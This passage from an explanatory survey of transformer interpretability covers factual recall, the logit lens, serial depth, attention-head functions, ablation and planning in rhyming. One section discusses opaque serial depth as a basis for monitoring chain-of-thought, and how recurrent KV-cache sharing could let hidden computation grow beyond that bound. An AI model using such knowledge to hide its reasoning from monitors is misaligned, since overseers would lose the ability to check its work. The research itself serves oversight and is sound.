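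Kamath and colleagues could only partly explain how the "correct answer" feature arises. It receives input from a same-token feature that represents 1945 as the end of the war, and from "end of World War 2" features in the question. The rest of the computation is in the part of the vectors that their features do not reconstruct.

Such gaps are common. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. The two cases show that a forward pass can contain ordered intermediate steps, but not how often this happens.

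### How MLP layers supply facts

The prompt about the war does not state that it ended in 1945. That information has to come from the model's parameters, and researchers generally locate much of it in the MLP layers. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, build on an observation from 2021 that an MLP has the same form as attention:

MLP(x) = Σ φ(x · k(j)) u(j)

Here x is the vector at one position, and the sum runs over the MLP's neurons. Each neuron j has a key k(j), which determines what it responds to, and a value u(j), which it writes to the residual stream. The function φ sets negative matches to zero or close to zero. The MLP's keys and values are parameters fixed during training, so the MLP retrieves what the model learned then. Attention instead retrieves information from the context, because the model computes attention's keys and values from the current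 text.

Suppose the vector at "Dallas" has a dot product of 3 with one neuron's key and −2 with another's. If the first neuron's value vector represents "in Texas", the MLP adds three times that vector, and the second neuron adds nothing. The weights do not have to add up to 1, so an MLP can retrieve many things at once. In real models, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things and a fact is spread over many neurons, so one neuron per fact is a simplification.

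The usual account of factual recall combines this lookup with attention. In the early layers, attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, so that "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" represents the player and not the country. MLPs at that position then add facts about him to the vector, such as his sport and nationality. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt copy the fact needed to answer the question from that vector.

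The causal mask makes it useful to separate adding facts from selecting one. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the vector at "Jordan" cannot depend on the later word "sport". The model has to add several facts at "Jordan" before it has any information about which one is relevant, and it selects one at the last position. If the word "sport" comes before the name, the facts added at "Jordan" can depend on the question.

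### Watching a prediction form

The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits. Researchers can also apply it, with the usual rescaling, to the vector after any earlier layer. This readout, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 as the logit lens, gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the vector.

The following invented example uses a vocabulary of three tokens and the last position of the Dallas prompt.

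| Read out after | Logits for "the", "Texas", "Austin" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 2, 0, 0 | 79%, 11%, 11% |
| Layer 16 | 2, 3, 1 | 24%, 67%, 9% |
| Layer 24 | 2, 3, 6 | 2%, 5%, 94% |

A readout like this would show "Texas" rising first and "Austin" overtaking it. Researchers have seen a comparable sequence in multilingual models. According to Lindsey and colleagues, several groups used the logit lens and activation patching to show that intermediate layers hold a representation close to English, which the final layers convert into the language of the text.

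Because the residual stream is a sum, we can also divide the logit of "Austin" among the components that wrote to the stream. In the example, the layers between 16 and 24 raise the logit by 5, and each head or MLP in those layers accounts for part of the increase. Chen and colleagues point out that this method, direct logit attribution, misses any influence that passes through later components. A head that writes "Texas" in layer 12 may add nothing directly to the logit of "Austin", even if later layers could not produce "Austin" without it.

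Like a probe, a readout does not show that later layers use the information it detects. Early layers can also hold information in directions that the unembedding matrix does not pick up, so the model may already have computed a token that is absent from the readout.

### Which routes information can take

Information moves up through the layers in the residual stream and forward through the text by attention. A head in layer 20 reads the keys and values that layer 20 computed at earlier positions, and these depend only on what layers 1 to 19 had produced there. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, state the rule formally. The vector at position t after layer ℓ can draw on the vectors at earlier positions only from layers below ℓ:

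{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}

If layer 30 computes at "Dallas" that the city is in Texas, only heads in layers 31 and above can read that result at later positions, even though the program has already computed it and may hold it in the KV cache. The top layer's output does not enter the cache. Wang and colleagues call such results "depth-frozen".

In *information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist explains that this restriction exists for the sake of training. A training text is complete from the start, so the program can run layer 1 at every position at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at the second token needed the output of layer 30 at the first, the program would have to finish the first token before starting the second, much as in older recurrent networks. The restriction may look pointless when a model generates text, because the program already finishes each token before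 starting the next.

Within these limits, there are very many routes. Suppose information has to move m positions forward and n layers up, from one attention layer to another. It passes n + 1 attention layers on the way. In each of them, it can stay at its position or jump ahead, as long as the jumps add up to m. The number of ways to divide the distance is

C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

By this count, information can move two positions forward and one layer up by three routes. It can cross both positions in the lower layer, one in each layer, or both in the upper layer. For ten positions and ten layers, there are 184,756 routes. The true number is higher because each jump can use any head in its layer, and at each layer the information can pass through the MLP or bypass it.

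The number of routes does not measure how much the model uses them. What a route passes on depends on the product of the attention weights along it. Leaving aside the effect of the matrices, a route of ten jumps with a weight of 0.1 each passes on one ten-billionth of what a single jump with a weight of 1 would. Contributions from different routes can also cancel out. All routes to a position end in the same residual stream, so extra routes do not increase how much information it can hold.

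The routes that matter are hard to find because the number of possible chains of heads is exponential. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by breaking the residual stream into features at every layer, so that each arrow in their graphs spans a single layer. Chen and colleagues worked backwards from a prediction, gave each route a positive or negative score, and dropped those with negligible scores. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". On 97 of 100 prompts, the correct name received more credit than any other token. The first "Bob" also retained credit for promoting its own name, while the second did not. This difference disappeared in control sentences with three distinct names, which suggests that the scores reflect the repetition and not just which words are present.

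### A limit on serial steps

Every step along a route goes up or forward, never down. In a model with 64 layers, a chain of dependent steps can therefore pass through at most 64 attention parts and 64 MLPs. A longer text gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but does not raise this limit.

Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier research in which models failed at two-step recall because the second step came too late. For example, if a model identifies Texas only in layer 40, but the MLPs that could supply its capital are in layer 25, it cannot go back to them. That research proposed giving earlier layers access to information from later ones.

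Counting layers is a rough measure, because the operations inside a layer also take several steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break a model down into operations with at most two inputs and measure depth as the longest chain of these operations between readable tokens. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers requires 1,023 additions but only ten rounds, because a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. At maximum text length, the depth is at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the text length adds only eight rounds in the smallest model. A more efficient arrangement of the operations could reduce these figures.

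Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different operations and arrive at an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter version has 64 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. For a model with these dimensions, the chain has about 5,060 steps for a text of 1,024 tokens and about 5,500 for one of 131,072. Making the text 128 times as long therefore lengthens the chain by only 9%.

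Sheffield and colleagues found that depth among open models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No open model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000. Kimi K3 is unusually deep for its number of layers, which they attribute to the layers that update a running state from token to token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they consider this a flaw in their measure, because its long chain consists of operations that involve very little computation.

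### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theorists ask which problems a fixed design can solve as the input grows. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. The paper makes this comparison because a transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is, so it resembles a family of circuits that become wider but not deeper.

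TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length.

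Many step-by-step problems appear to lie outside TC⁰, but that is hard to prove. One example, evaluating a nested formula of "and", "or" and "not", belongs to a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. As of March 2026, nobody had proved that the two classes differ. Some limits on transformers can be proved without assuming that they differ. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes such proofs for multi-layer language models. These proofs instead restrict the product of the number of heads, the vector size and the numerical precision.

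Planning has a similar limit. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem cannot solve such decision problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. This does not rule out simple plans, such as choosing a word in advance.

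These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but real models have a maximum input length. We can't use them to determine the length at which a particular model will fail, and a model can solve short cases of a problem that it could not solve in general.

### Writing as a way back to the first layer

A model can continue a chain of steps that is too long for one pass by writing down an intermediate result. If Haiku answered the Dallas question by first writing "Dallas is in Texas", the token "Texas" would enter the next pass as an embedding. Every layer could then read it, including the layers that had already run when the model first identified the state. With T written tokens and L layers, the longest possible chain grows from about L steps to about T × L. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought.

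According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a proof about what a transformer can learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those it trained on. With a finite set of tokens and standard position information, this remains within TC⁰, even with written steps. That result depends on a particular theoretical model of learning.

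Practical experiments also show a benefit from writing out intermediate steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes a 2021 test in which researchers trained a six-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The model solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out the steps and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly. Depth may not account for the whole difference, because worked solutions also give a model more to learn from than bare answers.

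Wang and colleagues note that a token carries at most log₂ |V| bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, that is about 18 bits, whereas a vector of 5,120 16-bit numbers takes up 81,920. The rest of the information can stay in the KV cache, but only layers above the one that computed it can read it. If a model has worked out a plan in its upper layers, then at the next token either those layers can read what they stored, or the model can write something that makes the plan available from the first layer up.

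Newer designs add a third. Wang and colleagues feed the top layer's vector back into the bottom of the network along with the token, after scaling each of the vector's numbers by a gate computed from that token. Their one-billion-parameter models matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and sometimes produced shorter reasoning. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), each part of a layer can also use what deeper layers computed at the previous position. In both designs, the longest chain no longer has to pass through text, so by Sheffield and colleagues' measure, the depth between readable tokens grows with every token the model generates. The longest possible chain is still not much longer than T × L, a length that written tokens already allow.

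Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, normally raise the limit only by the number of loops. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) describes an exception. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has cache space for only five, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop at the next token can then read the sixth loop's result from the previous token. Each token still gets only ten loops, but a chain of computation can grow longer with every token, regardless of which words the model writes.

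The public does not know whether any leading commercial model works this way. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computational depth of its frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Baert objects that Pachocki did not specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole response. Baert also gave OpenAI's models long chains of arithmetic and let them write only the final number. Astra handled chains about four times as long as the next best model, but on some tests it appeared to predict the result with statistical shortcuts. On versions that made such shortcuts harder, it still handled chains about three times as long. Astra's lead could come from a different architecture or from better use of an ordinary one, and testing only final answers cannot show which.

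## What individual heads do, and how well this is understood

Large models have thousands of attention heads, and researchers have studied only a few of them closely. A head's attention weights are the easiest thing to observe about it, and a program can display them as a coloured map over the text. Many people have treated these maps as explanations of a model's output.

### Attention weights as explanations

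In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of networks that classify texts, for example by judging whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. But they could construct weights that favoured entirely different words and left the prediction almost unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random also often made little difference.

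Part of the reason may be that many of these networks were recurrent, so the vector at each word already contained information about its neighbours. If the weight moves from "terrible" to the next word, the network may still have the information that the reviewer disliked the film. The weights were a better guide in simpler networks, which average word vectors without first mixing information between them. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that they often had to remove many words before a network changed its decision. The words with the highest weights did generally matter more than those with the lowest.

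Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the existence of alternative weights does not make the original ones meaningless. On some of the datasets, a network that gave every word the same weight did about as well, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains anything. They also copied the attention weights of a recurrent network into a simpler network that processed each word separately. The simpler network did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, but the alternative weights did not help it much. The recurrent network's learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, even though other weights could produce the same output.

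An attention weight also does not reflect the length of the vector it multiplies. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and the vector it copies from that token has length 0.1, the contribution has length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction that accounts for these lengths. The corrected figure still does not show whether later layers use, ignore or cancel the contribution.

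To find out, researchers can change the attention weights directly. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things people may mean by a head's function: that the head attends to a certain word, that the model needs it to do so, or that the model would improve if it did so more. The team tested the second and third by adjusting a head's scores until the chosen word received 1% or 99% of the weight. In the earlier example with "Sally", "smiled" and "she", giving "smiled" 99% would mean raising its score from 0 to about 6.9.

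The task was to translate words such as pronouns, whose correct form can depend on an earlier sentence. When EuroLLM 1.7B had to predict the pronoun, a head in layer 14 attended strongly to the matching point in the English text. Varying this attention weight between 1% and 99% made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The team suspects this is because other heads attend to the same place. For a head in layer 21, forcing the weight to 99% raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.7%.

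### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A head can also look simpler than it is if researchers study it on only one task. Luger and colleagues therefore examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text. One was an early-layer head that earlier research had linked to line breaks. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to compute the width of the line. On other text, it did two unrelated things:

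- Haiku splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- It often attends from a later part of a long word to an earlier one, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, and few of the examples the researchers examined fell outside them. A single head can keep such functions apart because it can write to many directions in the residual stream, and later layers can read each direction separately. A single MLP neuron can't do this because it always writes along the same direction.

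When the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had seen no sign of this cut-off in the attention weights or the matching features, since the features simply represented "1" and the three digits after it.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions turned out to have a broader function. The texts that activated it most included a program that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case that the researchers analysed, the head's key responded to features for content that the model had marked as relevant, its query responded to features for being about to produce such content, and its OV circuit copied it.

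The features differed from case to case. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. In the residual stream, the various "relevant content" features are nearly perpendicular to each other, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. For instance, a key matrix that adds a vector's two numbers turns the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both into 1, so a query that matches one also matches the other. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they have examined only a handful of cases and have no description of it precise enough to test.

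The third head works in the middle layers and mostly attends between places, people and teams. The researchers noticed that it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known as a Net. They then wrote 185 sentences, each of which named five cities and said they were all in one country, when one was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. A head that ignored where the cities were would have done this in about 20%.

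The query and key matrices explain this result. In the residual stream, a country's vector points slightly towards those of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one). After the head's projections, the similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, while for other cities it is close to zero. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities, and the softmax shifts their weight to the other tokens, so the head can favour a foreign city without having to detect that it is foreign. For example, if four of the country's own cities each score −2 and a foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the weight.

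On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the examples that activated the head had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from the same region. The same head also attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" in the text about Zambia, which the tokens alone could not explain. The 98% result is good evidence for one mechanism in this head, but it does not show that this mechanism is all the head does.

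### One function spread over several heads

The opposite problem, which researchers call attention superposition, arises if several heads share a function that none of them performs alone. Suppose two heads each split their attention equally between "Sally" and "smiled". The first head's OV circuit maps both tokens to +2 along one direction in the residual stream. The second head's maps "Sally" to +2 and "smiled" to −2 along the same direction. After weighting, "Sally" contributes +1 through each head, or +2 in total, while "smiled" contributes +1 and −1, which cancel. Together the heads transmit only "Sally" along this direction, even though each attends equally to both tokens.

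Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for this in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of an attention layer using 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. A comparison version, in which each feature had to use a single head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

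The researchers treated this as moderate evidence for superposition. A feature that can combine heads has more freedom to fit the data than one tied to a single head, so we would expect it to have some advantage. It is harder to explain the difference in how easy the features were to interpret by this extra freedom.

A second experiment suggested that functions also spread across layers. The team trained one sparse autoencoder on the values of all heads in layers 4 and 10 together, and one on each layer separately. At equal accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. But the team had chosen layers 4 and 10 because they contained the clearest induction heads, so these layers may have more in common than most pairs.

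Jermyn and colleagues described their results as preliminary. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of superposition in a real language model. The measurements make it likely, but nobody has yet separated a specific case into its components.

### What happens when a head is removed

Removing a head can give a misleading measure of what it contributes, because the rest of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that does this in sentences like the earlier one about Alice, Bob and the drink. The head normally adds only 0.07 to the lead of the correct name over the wrong one, but it adds 0.21 once the main heads for this task are removed. A researcher who removed only this head would therefore conclude that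 it hardly matters.

When a head is removed, the rest of the model usually compensates only partly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many heads in later layers, but it was not complete for any of them. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to compensation of 0.97 logits. Slightly more than half of this came from changes in the outputs of other heads and MLPs, excluding a group of heads that normally suppress copied words.

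It is less clear that other components take over when a head is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the removed signal. Suppose a head raises the logit of the right answer by 3, and a later component always subtracts a third of whatever that head writes, leaving a net increase of 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 3. The later component seems to have compensated for a third of the loss, although it followed the same rule as before.

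Removing a head completely cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually and fitted a line to each later component's contribution:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact and 0 when it is gone. The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is negative if the component opposes the signal. For example, the figures for the GPT-2 head above would give own = 0.21 and γ = −0.14, which predicts a contribution of 0.14 when the signal is at half strength. A dormant backup would instead stay near 0.07 until most of the signal was gone.

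The team tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 directions that the main signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to it, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths reasonably well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. This is strong evidence that much of what looks like repair is opposition stopping. But other smooth curves might fit as well as a line, and the team chose the 81 directions because they wrote words for truth or falsity, so the result does not rule out genuine backups elsewhere.

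Under either account, the measured effect of removing a head is its contribution minus whatever the rest of the model compensates for. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, freezing the other heads' attention more than halved the number of heads that Kamath and colleagues had to steer. The original figure of 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads therefore partly reflects how the model reacts to an intervention, as well as how many heads normally perform the task.

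A function can also need many heads because each contributes only a little. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models answering questions about pictures that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, disabling a group of 21 heads changed many answers. For 85.5% of those answers, disabling any single head in the group was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. How widely a function is spread across heads differs between models, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another.

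### A stress test for claims about roles

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence before they assign a role to a head. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined whether the usual combination is enough, using three models with seven to eight billion parameters and simple tasks with numbers, dates and times. Quirke added a demanding test, moving a head's output into a prompt for a different operation. If the head carries the instruction "add", the model should then add even when the prompt is for subtraction.

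A first-layer head in Qwen2.5-7B did well on the usual tests for calculations with clock times. It was the most important of five heads Quirke selected for this task.

| Test | What Quirke did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Disabled all five heads | The right answer became about 6.5 times less probable, compared with at most 1.6 times in other tasks |
| Decodability | Trained a simple classifier on the outputs of selected heads | It recognised the type of task in 77 to 91% of cases in this model |
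| Repair | Restored the leading head's output on the prompt | 82% of the damage disappeared |
| Transfer | Moved that head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The addition prompt's answer became about 3.4 times as probable |

A control undermines the apparent success of the last result. Quirke also moved the head's output between two prompts that asked for the same operation, so there was no new operation to transfer. The answer to the source prompt still became about 3.8 times as probable. The head was evidently transferring general information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add. This is plausible for a first-layer head, whose input is little more than the tokens themselves.

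No head in the study passed all four tests. In some cases, moving a head's output had almost no effect or pushed the answer in the wrong direction. The usual evidence can therefore show that a head matters and that its output contains information about the task, but not that the head selects the operation.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method could also have missed an instruction that a head carries too weakly to override the prompt, or shares with other heads. When the prompt left the task open, the method detected a known task representation, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same representation had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

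A head can have a real function even if moving its output into a different context doesn't transfer that function. For example, a head may only help the model read clock times, and moving its output may never turn subtraction into addition. The transfer test matters for stronger claims, such as that a head stores an instruction or a goal. If a head's output represented a goal, putting it into a different context should push the model's behaviour towards that goal, and by more than any other output from the same text would.

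### What a full explanation would require

A full account of a head would predict where it attends in new text, what it writes and how later layers use it. Luger and colleagues add that the description has to hold across all kinds of text. One could then check it against every example and look for exceptions, such as the years after 1986. For a head with several functions, they also propose building a separate head for each function and testing whether these heads together reproduce the original's output.

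Predicting where a head attends is the hardest part of understanding it. A head with queries and keys of 128 numbers can compare tokens in up to 128 independent ways at once, and a person can easily interpret only a few. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split each head's QK circuit into these single comparisons and traced which earlier components supplied the information for each. They removed the most influential pieces one by one until the head no longer attended to the token in question. Another language model wrote a short description of each piece. In a statistical test, the description fitted better than chance for 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. These figures come from a single task, and a description that fits better than chance can still be vague.

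The same study found that a head can receive different information even within one task. In sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, heads in GPT-2 Small identified the right name differently depending on the order of the names. A label such as "finds the right name" would be correct for both orders but would hide this difference.

Lee and colleagues' method can isolate the part of a head that compares a particular property, but researchers have to choose the property beforehand. In small test heads, it also failed to separate two properties correctly when they needed more dimensions than the head had.

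Most methods also examine one pair of tokens at a time, so they miss rules that depend on competition between tokens. A head could follow the rule "attend to a name if there is one, otherwise to a pronoun" just by scoring names higher than pronouns. Luger and colleagues do not know how common such rules are.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, doubt that naming heads one by one will ever produce a theory, because a growing list of names does not show how heads are related. They looked instead for general patterns across ten models, and found that words with little content of their own, such as "he", tended to take in more from their context than specific words such as "Newton". This pattern describes the average behaviour of many heads, but it can't be used to predict what a particular head will do in a particular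 sentence.

Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head might be the first complex head to be fully explained. They are still far from describing it completely, and they do not know whether other heads share its function.

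## Whether models prepare for words they have not yet written

A model could in principle choose a word before writing it and pick the words leading up to it accordingly, because the KV cache makes information computed at earlier tokens available at later ones. Researchers have looked for this mainly in rhyming couplets, where the second line must end on a certain sound but has several words before the rhyme.

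### How later words shape earlier computation

Training on next tokens seems to reward only the prediction of the next token. But the loss covers every prediction in a text, and a late prediction depends on keys and values from earlier positions. Training therefore also adjusts what the model computes at those earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training signal as a sum over pairs of positions:

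signal = Σ ∂ℓ(j) / ∂θ(i), for all positions i and all j ≥ i

Here θ(i) is the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ(j) is the loss of the prediction at position j. Each term measures how a small change in θ(i) would affect ℓ(j). The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, and the terms with j > i improve later predictions.

In the "Aunt Sally" text, for example, a head marks "Sally" as the token after "Aunt". The mark hardly helps the model predict the full stop after "Sally", but it lowers the loss at the second "Aunt", nine tokens after the first. The model learns to write the mark mainly because of the terms with j > i.

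Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways information at one position can become useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it does not help predict the next one. With "breadcrumbs", the model computes something that helps predict the next token and happens to help later as well. For example, information that a story takes place on a river can help the model predict both the next word and a word ten words later.

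To separate the two, the team trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training never rewards an earlier position for helping a later one.

The ordinary model did much better than the myopic one on an artificial task that required preparation. A two-layer model read a series of random numbers. At most positions it only had to repeat the current number x, but at some it had to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. The ordinary model computed each sine as soon as it read the number, although it had no use for the result there. It did this even when only 1% of positions required a sum, so that any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Its error was then 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

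On ordinary text the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier tokens reached 5.33, so about 94% of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching. The gap grew with model size in tests of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But all the texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

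*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the method, because in Wu and colleagues' myopic models, later losses could still train the matrices that turn earlier vectors into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too, which makes any use of context harder to learn. Their myopic models learned simple grammar about as well as ordinary ones, but could not learn an artificial task that needs a two-step circuit like an induction head.

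Rofin and colleagues also point to a third source of features that do not help with the next token. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can appear at others where it is not. Finding such a feature therefore does not prove that the model is pre-caching.

The team then compared how much removing each feature in Gemma 2 2B changed the next prediction with how much it changed later ones. They also trained a simple readout to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the residual stream. The readout tended to rely less on features that mainly affected later predictions. In ordinary text, then, researchers can decode coming words mostly because of breadcrumbs, features that help predict the next word and also carry information about later ones. This result is an average over many texts, so it does not rule out preparation in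 tasks such as rhyming.

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Many studies have treated a successful probe for a future word as evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that this test is far too broad. For example, if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can learn to predict, when the model has just written 2, that 6 will come two numbers later. But the model only has to add 2 to the last number at each step, so it doesn't need to represent 6 until it is time to write it.

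They therefore set two causal conditions. In forward planning, the model has a representation of a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to write that word or concept. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that word or concept.

A model can meet the first condition without the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning, but it would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is". This is unlikely, because "is" follows naturally whatever the capital is called.

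Probing results also depend heavily on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held considerable information about tokens further ahead. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), information about future tokens fell off sharply with distance when Llama and Qwen models generated random samples. As the text came to include more of a model's own output, its later tokens became far more predictable, and Qwen's became almost perfectly predictable. The paper interprets this as a model settling into a plan. But a longer list also gives the model more of a pattern to continue, as in the 0, 2, 4, 6 example.

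### "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to meet both conditions in one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

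To test for forward planning, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at that token, so later positions have to retrieve the information from there by attention.

The evidence for backward planning concerns the word "like". In its attribution graph, the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which in turn promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison, so the planned word had influenced the structure of the line as well as its ending.

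The team also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. Some of these endings did not rhyme. After a line ending in "Claude", for example, Haiku wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". As in the Dallas example, the result depends on how strongly the team steered the model, which they did not report for this experiment. Suppressing a feature that Haiku had activated by itself gives better evidence of what the feature normally does, but the detailed version of that experiment covers a single couplet.

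Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or it may have had a plan that their features did not capture.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, the model has to prepare only one word. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and a model can choose "an" over "a" only if it already has information about the noun.

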